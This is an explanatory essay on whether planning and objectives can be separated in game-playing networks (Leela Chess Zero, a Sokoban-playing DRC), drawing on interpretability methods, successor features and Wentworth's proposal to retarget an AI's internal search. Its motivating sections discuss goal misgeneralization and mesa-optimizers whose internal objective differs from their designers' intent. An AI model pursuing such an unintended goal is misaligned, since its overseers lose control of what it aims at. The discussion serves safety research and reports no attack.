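# Planning and evaluation in game-playing neural networks: whether they can be separated

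## The question, the two games and the methods

Chess programs and puzzle solvers have traditionally planned with a search routine that tries moves, follows the replies and compares the resulting positions. Some neural networks that learn to play such games do part of this work internally. Given a position, they represent moves several turns ahead and use them to choose the current move, without a separate search program. The two best-studied cases are the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, and a family of recurrent networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares.

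The chess network's planning leads toward checkmate, and the Sokoban network's toward filled targets. "Redirecting" means changing the objective of this existing planning machinery without retraining it. For example, someone might want lines of play that lose a chess game as fast as possible, or Sokoban plans that park every box against a wall. If the planning runs independently of the network's learned preferences, a limited change in the right place should be enough, but if those preferences run all through the planning, no such place exists and a new objective would need new planning.

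Interest in the question comes largely from people who study the risks of advanced AI. If planning and preference are separate inside a trained network, the network could plan skilfully toward an aim that nobody intended, but someone who found where the aim is represented could correct it and keep the skill. Erik Jenner, who led the main study of look-ahead in the Leela network, told Filan in the interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* that worries about models with internal search or planning partly motivated the work, and that it would be useful to detect such planning and then locate it. He also thought, in hindsight, that the project's effect on those risks was probably modest, and that chess gives unusually clean results. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network That Plays Sokoban*, released their planning network hoping it would help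 others identify a model's goal and so catch goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system competently pursues a goal other than the one its designers meant.

### The parts of a search

Before asking whether one part of a planner can change while the rest stays, it helps to know what the parts are. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, list four components that any search algorithm needs:

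1. A representation of states, which encodes where the pieces or boxes stand.
2. A transition model, which gives the state that follows from an action. If the player pushes a box to the right, it moves one square to the right, unless a wall or another box blocks it.
3. A rule for what to expand, which decides which state to explore next. There are usually far too many to explore them all.
4. An evaluation, which picks the plan once the search ends.

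The last two vary from one algorithm to another. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, expands the state with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining, and compares finished routes by their actual length. The chess engine Stockfish orders the moves, prunes some of them, and evaluates the positions at the ends of its lines with a learned function. AlphaZero, the program that Leela Chess Zero recreates, uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which divides the search among moves based on the probabilities a network assigns to them and the results so far.

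The objective clearly matters to the evaluation but not to the transition model, since a knight can reach the same squares whether its player is trying to win or to lose. The expansion rule is harder to classify because, as Taufeeque and colleagues point out, what a search expands affects how the available first moves compare at the end. If someone replaced only the final evaluation, the program would still mostly search lines suited to the old objective.

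The words objective, evaluation and heuristic are also easy to confuse. An objective is the outcome that decides whether a plan succeeded, such as checkmate or all boxes on targets. An evaluation is a learned estimate of how good a position, move or plan is for that objective. The Leela engine (the network plus its tree search) contains both. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), the engine's search scores checkmates, stalemates and draws exactly, by the rules of chess, and uses the network's estimate for all other positions.

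A heuristic here is a learned shortcut that favours moves based on features of the current position, without working out their consequences. (Computer scientists also use "heuristic function" in a different sense, for the expansion rule in a search.) *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a knight fork, a knight move that attacks two pieces at once. A network could learn to favour forks from their geometry alone. This shortcut depends on the objective, since a fork is good only for a player who is trying to win, but it doesn't contain the objective as a separate quantity that someone could edit.

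Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, took a behaviourist approach to deciding whether a network plans. They looked for three properties: generalizing across a vast range of layouts, learning from fairly little data, and doing better with extra thinking time. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, define planning by what happens inside the agent. It must form sequences of possible future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. They deliberately leave open how the agent makes its predictions, so a network without an explicit model of its world can still qualify.

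The chess researchers claim less than this. They use "look-ahead" to mean that the network represents specific future moves, along at least one line of play, and uses them to choose its current move. Jenner and colleagues did not test for search, which means comparing several lines and choosing among them. Jenner described to Filan two possibilities that their experiments cannot distinguish. The network might start from an attractive checkmate and work back to the move that prepares it, or it might consider several candidate moves and judge each by its best follow-up. To redirect the network, someone would have to replace the checkmate it starts from in the first case, and its judgement of the follow-ups in the second.

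### The Leela network

The studies of look-ahead run the Leela engine's network without search, with one pass per position. The network is a 15-layer transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Jenner and colleagues report that it has 109 million parameters, as does Cruz (2025) in *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, but Sandmann and colleagues report about 95 million for the same model.

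A language model processes a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The Leela network instead processes the 64 squares of the board, with one token per square. It keeps a vector of 768 numbers for each square and updates it layer by layer. In every layer, 24 attention heads carry information between squares, each using a 64-by-64 table of weights that set how much each square takes from every other. This layout makes the network easier to interpret, because a researcher can examine the vector for the square h4 after the tenth layer, for example, and expect it to hold information related to h4. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), which describes the design and a newer version with 191 million parameters, lists this among the design's advantages.

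The 15 layers form a shared body that feeds two main outputs. The policy output is a set of probabilities over the legal moves. It computes a score for every pair of squares, one as the origin of a move and the other as its destination, then discards the illegal moves and turns the remaining scores into probabilities. The value output combines all 64 squares into an estimate of the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. (A minor third output estimates how many moves remain in the game.)

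When the network plays alone, it normally takes the top move of the policy output, so deleting the value output would leave its play unchanged. Any evaluation that goes into choosing that move must happen in the shared body or the policy output, so we can't treat the value output as the evaluation and everything else as the planner. The value output can also choose moves if someone runs the network on the position after each legal move and picks the best result. Monroe and colleagues found their newer network somewhat stronger when used this way, at 2466 points on the Elo scale of playing strength against 2374 for the policy output, but this took roughly twenty times the computation.

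The training explains why the two outputs relate as they do. Leela engines play games against themselves, running a tree search at each move. The search visits promising moves more often than others, and the policy output learns to match the shares of those visits. If the search makes 800 visits from a position and 600 of them go to one knight move, the policy output should give that move a probability of 0.75. In symbols, training minimizes

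−Σ π(a) log p(a),

where π(a) is the share of visits that move *a* received and p(a) is the probability that the network gives it. The value output learns to predict how the game ended. The particular network in these studies learned from search records that an earlier model had produced, as Jenner and colleagues note, but the targets are similar.

So the objective of winning shapes the policy output only indirectly. Game results train the value output, the value output guides the search, and the policy output learns to match the search's move choices over millions of positions.

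The original network receives the seven previous positions of the game as well as the current one. Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned a version that receives only the current position, because their experiments need altered positions, which have no natural history. Cruz also uses that version, while Sandmann and colleagues mostly use the original, and this difference affects later comparisons.

### Sokoban and the DRC

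Sokoban is a single-player puzzle on a grid of walls and floor. In the levels used in these studies, the player must push four boxes onto four targets in a playable area of eight by eight squares. The player moves up, down, left or right and pushes a box by walking into it. Boxes cannot be pulled, so a box in a corner stays there, and if the corner is not a target, the level is lost. Planning ahead therefore helps, because a push that looks like progress can make the level unsolvable, and this may not become apparent until twenty moves later.

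The rewards in training, as Taufeeque and colleagues give them, are:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Each step | −0.1 |
| A box goes onto a target | +1 |
| A box comes off a target | −1 |
| The level is solved | +10 |

Ignoring any discounting of later rewards, a player who solves a level in 30 steps without moving any box off a target collects 4 + 10 − 3 = 11 points, while one who takes 50 steps collects 9. The reward therefore favours short solutions as well as filled targets. How strongly it favours them depends on the set-up. Guez and colleagues report a penalty of 0.01 per step, which would reduce the difference between these two players from 2 points to 0.2.

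Guez and colleagues, at DeepMind, introduced the network that plays these levels, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM or DRC. A ConvLSTM is a recurrent unit, which carries a memory from one moment to the next. Its memory is laid out as a grid, and small filters update each cell from the cells around it. Most of the research examines DRC(3,3), which stacks three of these layers and runs the stack three times before every move, giving nine layers of computation in sequence. Each layer's memory has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid that lines up with the board, apart from small offsets in some cases. The memory persists between moves, so the network can keep a plan and improve it while it acts. A small ordinary network takes the last layer's output and produces a policy output and a value output, much as in the Leela network.

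Training is model-free. Nobody gives the DRC the rules of Sokoban or a simulator in which to try out pushes, and no part of its architecture copies a planning algorithm. It plays, collects rewards and adjusts. The basic form of the adjustment to the policy is

(g − v) ∇ log π(a),

where g is the reward that the agent went on to collect, v is what the value output had predicted, and π(a) is the probability that the policy gave to the action taken. If things went better than predicted, the action becomes more likely in that situation, and if they went worse it becomes less likely. The value output thus acts as a yardstick during training. It does not pick actions, and if the DRC has any transition model, it learned that model as a by-product of chasing reward.

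The DRC had no search to copy, unlike the Leela network, whose policy output learned by copying a search and might have picked up some of its tendencies. The published DRC results come from separately trained agents. Taufeeque and colleagues study one that trained for two billion steps on coloured images of the levels, while Bush and colleagues trained theirs for 250 million steps on a symbolic version of the board.

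### The methods

Researchers use a few techniques to find out what such networks compute. All of them work on activations, the numbers that a network's layers produce for a given input, or on the weights that produce them.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given fact from a network's activations. Bush and colleagues use linear probes, which multiply the activations by one list of weights per possible answer and choose the answer with the highest total. For each square of a Sokoban level, such a probe predicts whether a box will later leave that square going up, down, left or right, or never leave it. With 32 activations and five answers, it has only 160 weights. It is deliberately small because a large probe might work out the answer itself instead of finding it in the network. For the same reason, researchers train a second probe on the raw board, or on a network with random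 weights, and check that it does much worse. Even then, a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the network may not use it. Jenner told Filan that with the probe results alone he would have been "pretty worried" about any claim concerning the mechanism.

Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in a given activation. The researcher runs the network on a position and on an altered copy with a different best move, for instance one with a pawn added. They then rerun the original position, replacing one activation, such as the vector for a single square at a single layer, with its value from the altered run. If the output changes a lot, the network was relying on something in that activation that differs between the two positions. The result depends heavily on the alteration chosen. Jenner and colleagues look for alterations that change the Leela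 network's preferred move but barely affect a much weaker network, on the theory that look-ahead would detect a difference that simple heuristics miss.

The chess studies usually measure such changes in log-odds. If the network gives a move probability p, the move's log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), so a probability of 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0. A drop of 1.88 in log-odds lowers a probability of 50% to about 13%, and one of 90% to about 58%. Log-odds suit these networks because of how they turn scores into probabilities. Lowering one move's score, with the other scores fixed, lowers its log-odds by the same amount, whatever the starting probability.

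Ablation is a blunter method, in which the researcher sets a component to zero, or to its average value, and sees what fails. The component can be as large as a group of channels or as small as one entry in one attention table, a single number out of roughly 1.5 million in the Leela network. A crude enough ablation damages any network, because the later layers then receive values unlike anything in training. A convincing ablation therefore needs a comparison showing that ablations of similar or greater size elsewhere do much less harm.

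Steering tries to change a network's behaviour in a direction the researcher predicts beforehand. One way is to add a chosen vector to the activations. For example, Sandmann and colleagues compute the direction in activation space that shifts the Leela network's policy output toward a chess concept such as king safety, then add or subtract multiples of it. Another way is to scale the weights, as Taufeeque and colleagues do with the filters that lengthen plans in the DRC.

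Steering is the closest of these techniques to redirecting, but the two can differ considerably. If a researcher writes "push this box left" into the DRC's memory and the box then goes left, the researcher has changed one plan. To redirect the network, they would have to change the objective it plans toward, so that it forms its own plans for the new objective on levels where nobody has edited its memory.

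## What separation would mean, with a worked example

The difference between changing one plan and changing the objective is easiest to see in a problem small enough to solve by hand. In this example, a player moves along a corridor of five squares, numbered 0 to 4 from left to right. The player starts on square 2 and moves one square left or right each turn, and the game ends on square 0 or square 4. Entering square 0 earns a reward of 1, and no other move earns a reward. Each move of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9, so reaching square 0 sooner is worth more.

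### The Bellman equation

Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, describes such a problem with two functions. The transition function P(s′|s, a) gives the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. The reward function R(s, a) gives the reward to expect for taking that action. The value V(s) of a state is the discounted total that the best possible play would collect from there. The Bellman equation defines it by looking one move ahead. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, write it in essentially this form:

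V(s) = max over *a* of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states, and γ is the discount, here 0.9. The part in square brackets is the value of a single action, written Q(s, a). The transition model enters only through P and the objective only through R, so in principle we can replace R without changing P.

In the corridor, a step left from square 1 earns the reward at once, so V(1) = 1. A step left from square 2 earns nothing yet but leads to square 1:

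Q(2, left) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

From square 3, a step right ends the game with nothing, while a step left leads back to square 2, which is worth 0.9. So V(3) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and

Q(2, right) = 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729

The player should go left. The 0.729 is the value of stepping the wrong way, turning round and collecting the reward two moves late.

An agent that has solved the corridor could throw away P and R and keep only a table of Q values, which is all it needs to play. But each entry already combines P and R. The 0.9 for going left could come from a reward of 1 two moves away, a reward of 0.9 on the next move, or a 90% chance of a reward of 1 on the next move. We can't tell these cases apart from the number alone. Behaviour is ambiguous in a similar way, since many pairs of planner and reward can explain the same moves.

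### Moving the reward

Now suppose the reward moves from square 0 to square 4. How an agent copes depends on what it stored.

An agent with a transition model and a separate reward function R changes two entries of R and solves the Bellman equation again. The new Q-values mirror the old ones, with Q(2, right) = 0.9 and Q(2, left) = 0.729, so the agent goes right on its first attempt.

An agent with only the value table has no R to change. Its entry for going left from square 2 is still 0.9, so it goes left and collects nothing. After enough unrewarded visits to square 0, the agent starts turning back at square 1. But it also turns back at square 3, because its entry for stepping into square 4 is still zero from the old game. Unless it sometimes moves at random, it will move back and forth among the three middle squares forever.

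The third agent stores something in between. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced the successor representation, which records how often the agent should expect to visit each state in future, with later visits discounted. Suppose the agent learned it while following the policy "always left". For each first move, its table then gives the discounted number of times it will enter each square if it goes left ever after:

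| First move | Square 0 | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left from 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right from 2 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Left from 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right from 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent keeps the reward for entering each square in a separate list. To value a move, it multiplies each number in the row by that square's reward and adds the results. With the reward on square 0, the two moves from square 2 are worth 0.9 and 0.729, the same values the Bellman equation gives. With the reward on square 4, both moves from square 2 are worth zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. From square 3 it does find the reward, because one step right reaches it.

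The zeros are correct, because a player who always goes left after the first move will never get from square 2 to square 4. But the table describes a policy that no longer makes sense. If the agent had learned its table while moving at random, the same calculation would give about 0.60 for going right and 0.15 for going left, and the agent would choose correctly.

There is an algebraic reason for this. For a fixed policy, write *r* for the list of rewards and T for the table of one-step transitions under that policy. The values are then

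V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …) r = M r

where I is the identity matrix and M is the successor representation. The reward factors out completely. The Bellman equation, however, takes a maximum over actions, and which action wins depends on the reward. So the transitions that follow from best play change when the reward does, and no single M serves every objective.

Russek and colleagues showed the same limit in simulated mazes. Their agent learned to walk to one reward from two starting points, and was then placed directly on a square with a larger reward. From one of the starting points, it still headed for the smaller reward. This version of the agent had a model of single steps, but it predicted which squares it would visit by assuming it would keep its old habits. Ordinary planning with the Bellman equation solved the task, as did a variant of the agent that replayed 10,000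 remembered moves and, in each replay, assumed the best next action under the new rewards.

Larger learned agents have trouble with similar changes. *The LoCA Regret* (Van Seijen et al., 2020) introduced a test that resembles a big corridor, and *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi et al., 2022) simplified it. One end gives a reward of 4 and the other gives 2. After the agent has learned this, the reward at the better end drops to 1, and the agent trains only in a small zone around that end. To adapt, it must change its route from nearly every position, based on new experience from that zone alone.

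Wan and colleagues first tried three simple agents with learned models. All were about equally good at the original task, but only one adapted. One of the others failed because it updated values only for its current state. The other failed because its model predicted two steps ahead, and those predictions depended on the old policy, much like the successor table above. PlaNet and DreamerV2, two well-known neural agents with learned world models, also failed to adapt. MuZero, which plans with a learned model, had failed in the earlier study too.

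So an agent that contains a model can't necessarily pursue a new objective. But these agents also had to discover the new reward from experience, and some of the failures came from that learning. Someone who redirects a network would supply the new reward directly, which would remove that source of failure but not the dependence on old policies.

### Designs that keep the reward apart on purpose

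Some researchers build agents so that a user can change the objective. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, generalize the successor table from squares to features, such as "picked up an object of this class". They write the reward for a move as φ · w, where φ lists the features of the move and *w* lists what each feature is worth. The value of an action under a policy π is then

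Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

where ψ, the successor features, is the discounted total of each feature that the agent should expect if it takes the action and follows π afterwards. In the corridor, the features are the squares entered, and ψ is a row of the table. A new objective is a new *w*.

Each ψ still belongs to one policy, so Barreto and colleagues store a separate ψ for each of several policies. Their agent computes the value of each possible move under every stored policy, keeps the highest value for each move, and picks the move whose kept value is highest. If the corridor agent also stores the ψ for "always right", it values going right from square 2 at 0.9 and handles the moved reward correctly.

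This method can produce behaviour that none of the stored policies produces. Suppose the agent starts on square 2 and earns a reward of 1 each time it returns there. "Always left" and "always right" both earn nothing, but the combined agent steps off the square and back on indefinitely, which earns the highest possible discounted total, about 4.7.

How well this works for a new objective depends on the old ones. Barreto and colleagues prove that the loss compared with optimal play is at most

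2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × d + ε)

where *d* is the distance from the new *w* to the nearest one the agent has already solved, φ_max is the largest size of the feature list, and ε is the error in the stored values. For the corridor agent that knows only "always left", the bound comes to about 28, when no play can earn more than 1. The guarantee is useful for objectives close to familiar ones and empty for a reversal. In practice the method can do much better than its bound. A simulated robot arm trained on 4 of 12 target positions also improved on the other 8.

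In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, Touati and Ollivier (2021) aim to cover every objective at once. Their forward-backward representation consists of two learned functions, F and B. A vector *z* stands for the objective, and in state *s* the agent takes the action *a* with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. Training uses no rewards. It adjusts F and B until F(s, a, z) · B(s′, a′) matches how often the agent will reach *s′* and take *a′* there if it first takes *a* in *s* and then follows the policy for *z*. This frequency is relative to how common the pair (s′, a′) is in the training data.

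When someone later specifies a reward *r*, they compute

z = average of r(s, a) B(s, a) over the training data

and give the agent this *z*. Touati and Ollivier prove that if training was perfect, the resulting policy is optimal for *r*. In the corridor, the *z* for a reward on square 4 selects a policy of going right that the agent has already prepared. In the video game Ms. Pacman, their agent learned to reach chosen positions on the screen, and could avoid forbidden ones after someone subtracted the corresponding B vectors from *z*. It needed no retraining.

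The forward-backward agent isn't tied to a single past policy, but it depends on past exploration and on the length of *z*. It treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero. With vectors of 25 numbers, an agent in a small maze often stopped next to its goal instead of reaching it. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that an exact representation needs at least as many numbers as there are pairs of state and action, and that with fewer, the value estimates for some rewards can be wrong by any amount. A single eight-by-eight Sokoban level without inner walls allows about 38 million arrangements of four boxes and a player. With four moves in each arrangement, an exact representation would need vectors of about 150 million numbers. The problem is far smaller when the rewards depend on only a few features, such as the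 player's position, which Touati and Ollivier used in Ms. Pacman.

Zheng and colleagues also point out that the training is circular, since F depends on the policies and the policies depend on F. In a toy problem with three states, the usual method never settled on the exact solution. Their simpler version learns F and B for one fixed policy, the one that collected the data. It scored 24% higher on average across ten sets of control tasks, but it improves on that policy only once. If the data came from a player who nearly always went left, the simpler version would face the same difficulty as the successor agent on square 2, which needs one round of improvement to turn right at square 3 and another to learn that square 3 is now worth reaching.

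Neither the Leela network nor the DRC has an input like *w* or *z*. If either one keeps its objective separate from its planning, training happened to produce that separation.

### A scale of separation

"Separate" can mean at least three things for a planner and its objective, and each asks for more than the one before:

1. Separate places: the network represents the consequences of actions in some components and judges those consequences in others.
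2. Selective change: someone can change either part without breaking the other.
3. Competent redirection: given a new objective, the existing planning machinery produces good plans for it.

The corridor agent with only a value table has none of these three properties. The successor agent has separate places and selective change, because changing the list of rewards leaves its predictions about "always left" as accurate as before. However, it cannot be redirected competently from square 2. The agent with a model and a separate reward function has all three properties.

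To find evidence that a network plans and evaluates in separate places, researchers would need probes that locate predicted consequences in one set of components and evaluations in another. They would also need ablations showing that the network uses both when it chooses a move. The Leela network's policy and value outputs have different weights, but this isn't evidence of separation, because deleting the value output doesn't change which move the network chooses.

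The network's objective is harder to find than its evaluation of a position. Training a probe requires examples that differ in the property the probe detects. Researchers can train a probe for how good a position is because positions vary in quality, but the Leela network plays every game to win, so they have no examples with a different objective.

A standard test for selective change comes from psychology. Sternberg (1999) proposed that two parts of a mental process are separate modules if one experimental factor affects only the first part and another affects only the second. In a Sokoban network, one intervention should change where the network tries to put the boxes while its predictions of what a push does stay accurate. Another should change those predictions while the network still aims for the same squares. The measurements must be precise enough to detect small side effects, or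 a finding of no change means little. A failed attempt is weak evidence against separation, since the researcher may have picked the wrong intervention.

DreamerV2 has a recognizable reward predictor, but retraining it in one area still changed its predictions elsewhere. Wan and colleagues cleared its old data and retrained it near the end whose reward had dropped. Its prediction there became correct, but its reward predictions for the rest of the space became badly wrong.

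To show competent redirection, a researcher would change the objective once, leave the rest of the network alone, and run it on many unfamiliar levels, comparing its performance with that of a network trained for the new objective from the start. The new objective has to require different moves from the old one. If the corridor's reward moved from square 0 to square 1, the value-table agent would still make the right first move. The goal also has to be several moves away, because the successor agent would pass if every test began on square 3.

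Even a clear success would not show how the network did it. Van Seijen and colleagues note that very different internal processes can produce similar behaviour, and a forward-backward agent can switch objectives without planning when it acts. To conclude that someone has redirected a planner, we would also need evidence that the network looks ahead while it pursues the new objective.

### Changing a plan and changing an objective

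Many experiments on these networks change a plan, which is much easier than changing an objective. In the corridor, a researcher can make the value-table agent step right from square 2 by raising the table entry for that move to 1. The agent moves to square 3, where the entry for going left is still higher, so it returns to square 2 and repeats the loop while the edit stays in place. To get it to square 4, the researcher has to edit square 3 as well. In a corridor of 101 squares with the start in the middle, they would have to set the move on 50 squares, and they would already have to know the route. With the agent that has a separate reward function, the researcher only has to specify where the reward now is, and the agent computes the route.

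A successful edit to a plan shows that the network acts on the edited representation. But the same kind of edit works on the value-table agent, which has no separate objective, so a successful edit cannot be evidence that a network has one.

Researchers can test whether an intervention changed a network's objective or only its plan by changing the level afterward. Suppose that after the intervention, a Sokoban network starts pushing a box toward a new square, and a researcher then puts a wall in the way. If the intervention changed the objective and the planning still works, the network should find another route to that square when one exists. If it changed only the plan, we would not expect the network to look for another route there.

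## Theoretical reasons to expect or doubt separation

Nobody designed the Leela network or the DRC to have a replaceable objective, so if either has one, training produced it. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued that training tends to produce replaceable objectives. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), he proposed controlling an AI system by "retargeting" its search. A researcher would find the system's internal concept of the outcome its designers want, find its internal search process, and rewire the search to aim at that concept.

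The plan assumes that the system has a concept that can serve as the target, or at least concepts from which a researcher can build one. This assumption is fairly mild for a game-playing network. The Leela network's value output, for example, estimates the chance of losing, which is close to what a player who wanted to lose would need. The plan also assumes that training has produced a general-purpose search that accepts different goals, which is much more doubtful.

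Wentworth takes the second assumption from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". *Searching for Search* (2022) repeats this definition. A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that is itself an optimizer, and its internal objective may differ from the one its designers trained it on.

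The definition therefore assumes much of what we want to find out. A network that plans well but evaluates its plans with thousands of learned shortcuts would not be a mesa-optimizer, because it has no explicit objective function. An explicit objective also doesn't guarantee that someone can redirect the network. The successor agent in the corridor kept its rewards in a list that anyone could edit, but it still could not find the moved reward from square 2.

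### Why training might produce a general-purpose search

*What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (Wentworth, 2022) defines general-purpose search by its inputs and outputs. Such a search takes a problem or goal from a fairly wide range and returns a plan that solves the problem or does well on the goal. A route-finding program is a simple example, since it accepts any start and destination. The definition was a reply to the many readers of the proposal who pictured search as producing complete plans and discarding the bad ones, which is far too slow for most problems.

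Wentworth's main reason to expect such a search in trained networks is that training tends to find compact solutions. If a solution needs only some of a network's parameters, the others can take almost any value, so many settings of the network implement that solution and training is more likely to find one. When the problems vary enough, a few general components need fewer parameters than many specialised ones. Hubinger and colleagues had argued similarly that a network can save space by encoding how to search for good behaviour instead of encoding the behaviour itself.

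A compact search could still have its goal built in. Wentworth uses recursion to explain why the goal should be an input. A program looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can first look for one from Los Angeles to Sacramento, which is the same kind of problem with a different destination. If the search accepts any destination, it can call itself on these smaller problems, and the network needs to store only one copy of the search.

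Ivan Vendrov, commenting on Wentworth's follow-up, disputed the argument from compactness. Vendrov wrote that, on the standard explanation, training with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) finds solutions with small weights, and such solutions need not have short descriptions. Vendrov also argued that if large networks left most of their parameters free, researchers should be able to compress a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but they had managed a factor of about 2 before performance fell sharply. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a factor of 2 is already a lot of freedom, and that the freedom may lie in combinations of parameters, so that no single parameter is dispensable. Bushnaq also had some mathematics suggesting that small weights and short descriptions may roughly coincide. They did not settle the matter, but Vendrov found the post as a whole a strong reason to expect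 search algorithms resembling A* inside networks.

Vendrov's comment on recursion matters more for the two game networks, because only a recurrent network can call the same stored procedure repeatedly. The DRC is recurrent and reuses its layers, so it could apply one stored search to one subproblem after another. The Leela network is a transformer. It runs each layer only once per position, and each layer has its own weights, so it would have to learn the same procedure twice to use it in both the fifth layer and the tenth. Wentworth's argument for a goal that works as an input therefore gives some reason to expect one in the DRC and much less in the Leela network.

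### Heuristics that depend on the goal

In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that important AI systems would contain a retargetable search, because search takes much more computation than heuristics and training selects strongly for efficiency. A model limited to 10^15 operations cannot compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but the quality of the result would then depend mostly on how the model generated them.

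Replacing only the final criterion would then accomplish little, for the same reason as in a conventional search. If a Sokoban network generates ten plans that all push boxes toward targets, and the new criterion favors boxes against walls, the network can still only select the best of those ten plans.

Wentworth replied that efficient search doesn't have to rely on heuristics tied to one goal. A program can automatically generate the heuristics that A* uses by relaxing the problem, which means solving an easier version with some of the constraints removed. For example, without walls, the shortest path to a maze's exit is a straight line, and the length of that line helps the program choose which corridors to try first in the real maze. The same method works for any exit. Wentworth claims more broadly that heuristics tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal, because the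 constraints that make problems hard, such as walls or a shortage of time, are the same for many goals.

Some Sokoban heuristics carry over to a new objective and others don't. If we ignore the walls and the other boxes, the number of pushes a box needs is its distance to the target, counted in squares across and down. This calculation works wherever the target is, so it carries over to a new set of target squares. The rule "Never push a box into a corner that isn't a target" also carries over, as long as the new objective still requires each box to reach a particular square. But if the new objective is to park every box against a wall, a corner is a good place for a box, and the rule steers the network away from good plans.

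Chess heuristics such as the preference for forks also depend on the goal. In a comment summarizing Wentworth's follow-up, Leon Lang described heuristics as independent of the goal at least for similar types of goals. That qualification seems right, because each of Wentworth's examples concerns one type of goal, such as reaching a place or fitting an errand into a calendar, and the heuristic can take the particular goal as an input.

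A network could avoid this problem by generating new heuristics for each goal, but that takes extra computation every time, and these networks have little to spare. The Leela network would have to relax the planning problem, solve the easier version and use the answer, all within 15 layers. When winning is the only goal, storing heuristics for it takes less computation.

Shah and Wentworth had different systems in mind. Shah first pictured one big search with a single fixed goal, and asked why training would not fill it with heuristics specific to that goal. Wentworth pictured a system that repeatedly calls a search subroutine on new subproblems. Shah then asked what retargeting would mean in such a system, since another part already chooses the subroutine's goals. Wentworth answered that a researcher should replace only the goal of the "outermost call", which starts all the others, and leave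 the subroutine free to set subgoals. Shah accepted this design as plausible and saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail on it, but still expected real systems to rely more on tuning to their training domain and less on search.

Another commenter argued that specialized heuristics multiply the speed of a search, so a fully general search can't compete, and gave the example of a chess engine set to maximize its pawns. Someone else replied that a retargeted system could be inefficient and still good enough. Some designs can tolerate more inefficiency than others. A conventional search program that loses its heuristics can compensate by running for longer. The Leela network cannot add layers, so if redirecting made its planning less efficient, it would play worse. The DRC is in between, since it can take extra steps of computation before it moves.

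### A theorem about agents with many goals

These arguments concern what training is likely to produce. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any sufficiently capable agent must contain a world model, however the agent came about. They define a world model as an approximation of the transition function P(s′|s, a) with bounded error.

Their theorem covers environments with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent sees the full state, the transition probabilities stay constant, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent takes a goal as an input and chooses its actions without randomness. Each goal is a sequence of at most *n* sub-goals, such as "eventually reach this state" or "arrive in that state on the next move", or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent must succeed at least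 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

Under these conditions, someone who can only give the agent goals and watch its moves can work out an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For a transition with probability 0.7, the error is at most about 0.065 if the agent is perfect and handles sequences of 101 sub-goals. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible one, the limit rises to about 0.092. Both limits fall as the sequences get longer.

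The proof works by offering the agent bets. Take a corridor like the earlier one, but in which the game never ends and a step right from square 2 succeeds with probability 0.7, otherwise leaving the player in place. The player starts on square 1, and the goal offers two options:

- step left first, and then have at most *k* of the next ten attempts to step right from square 2 succeed;
- step right first, and then have more than *k* of those ten attempts succeed.

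The agent can't influence how many attempts succeed, so it can only choose the more likely option, and its first step shows which one it chose. With *k* = 6, the chance of at most six successes is about 35%, so a good agent steps right. With *k* = 7, the chance of at most seven is about 62%, so it steps left. Because its choice changes at seven out of ten, the estimate is 0.7.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's conditions. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

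The original theorem excludes agents that choose at random, but the Leela network and the DRC both produce probabilities over moves. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such agents, provided that δ is below one half. With a larger δ, an agent could choose between the two options at random, and its choices would reveal nothing.

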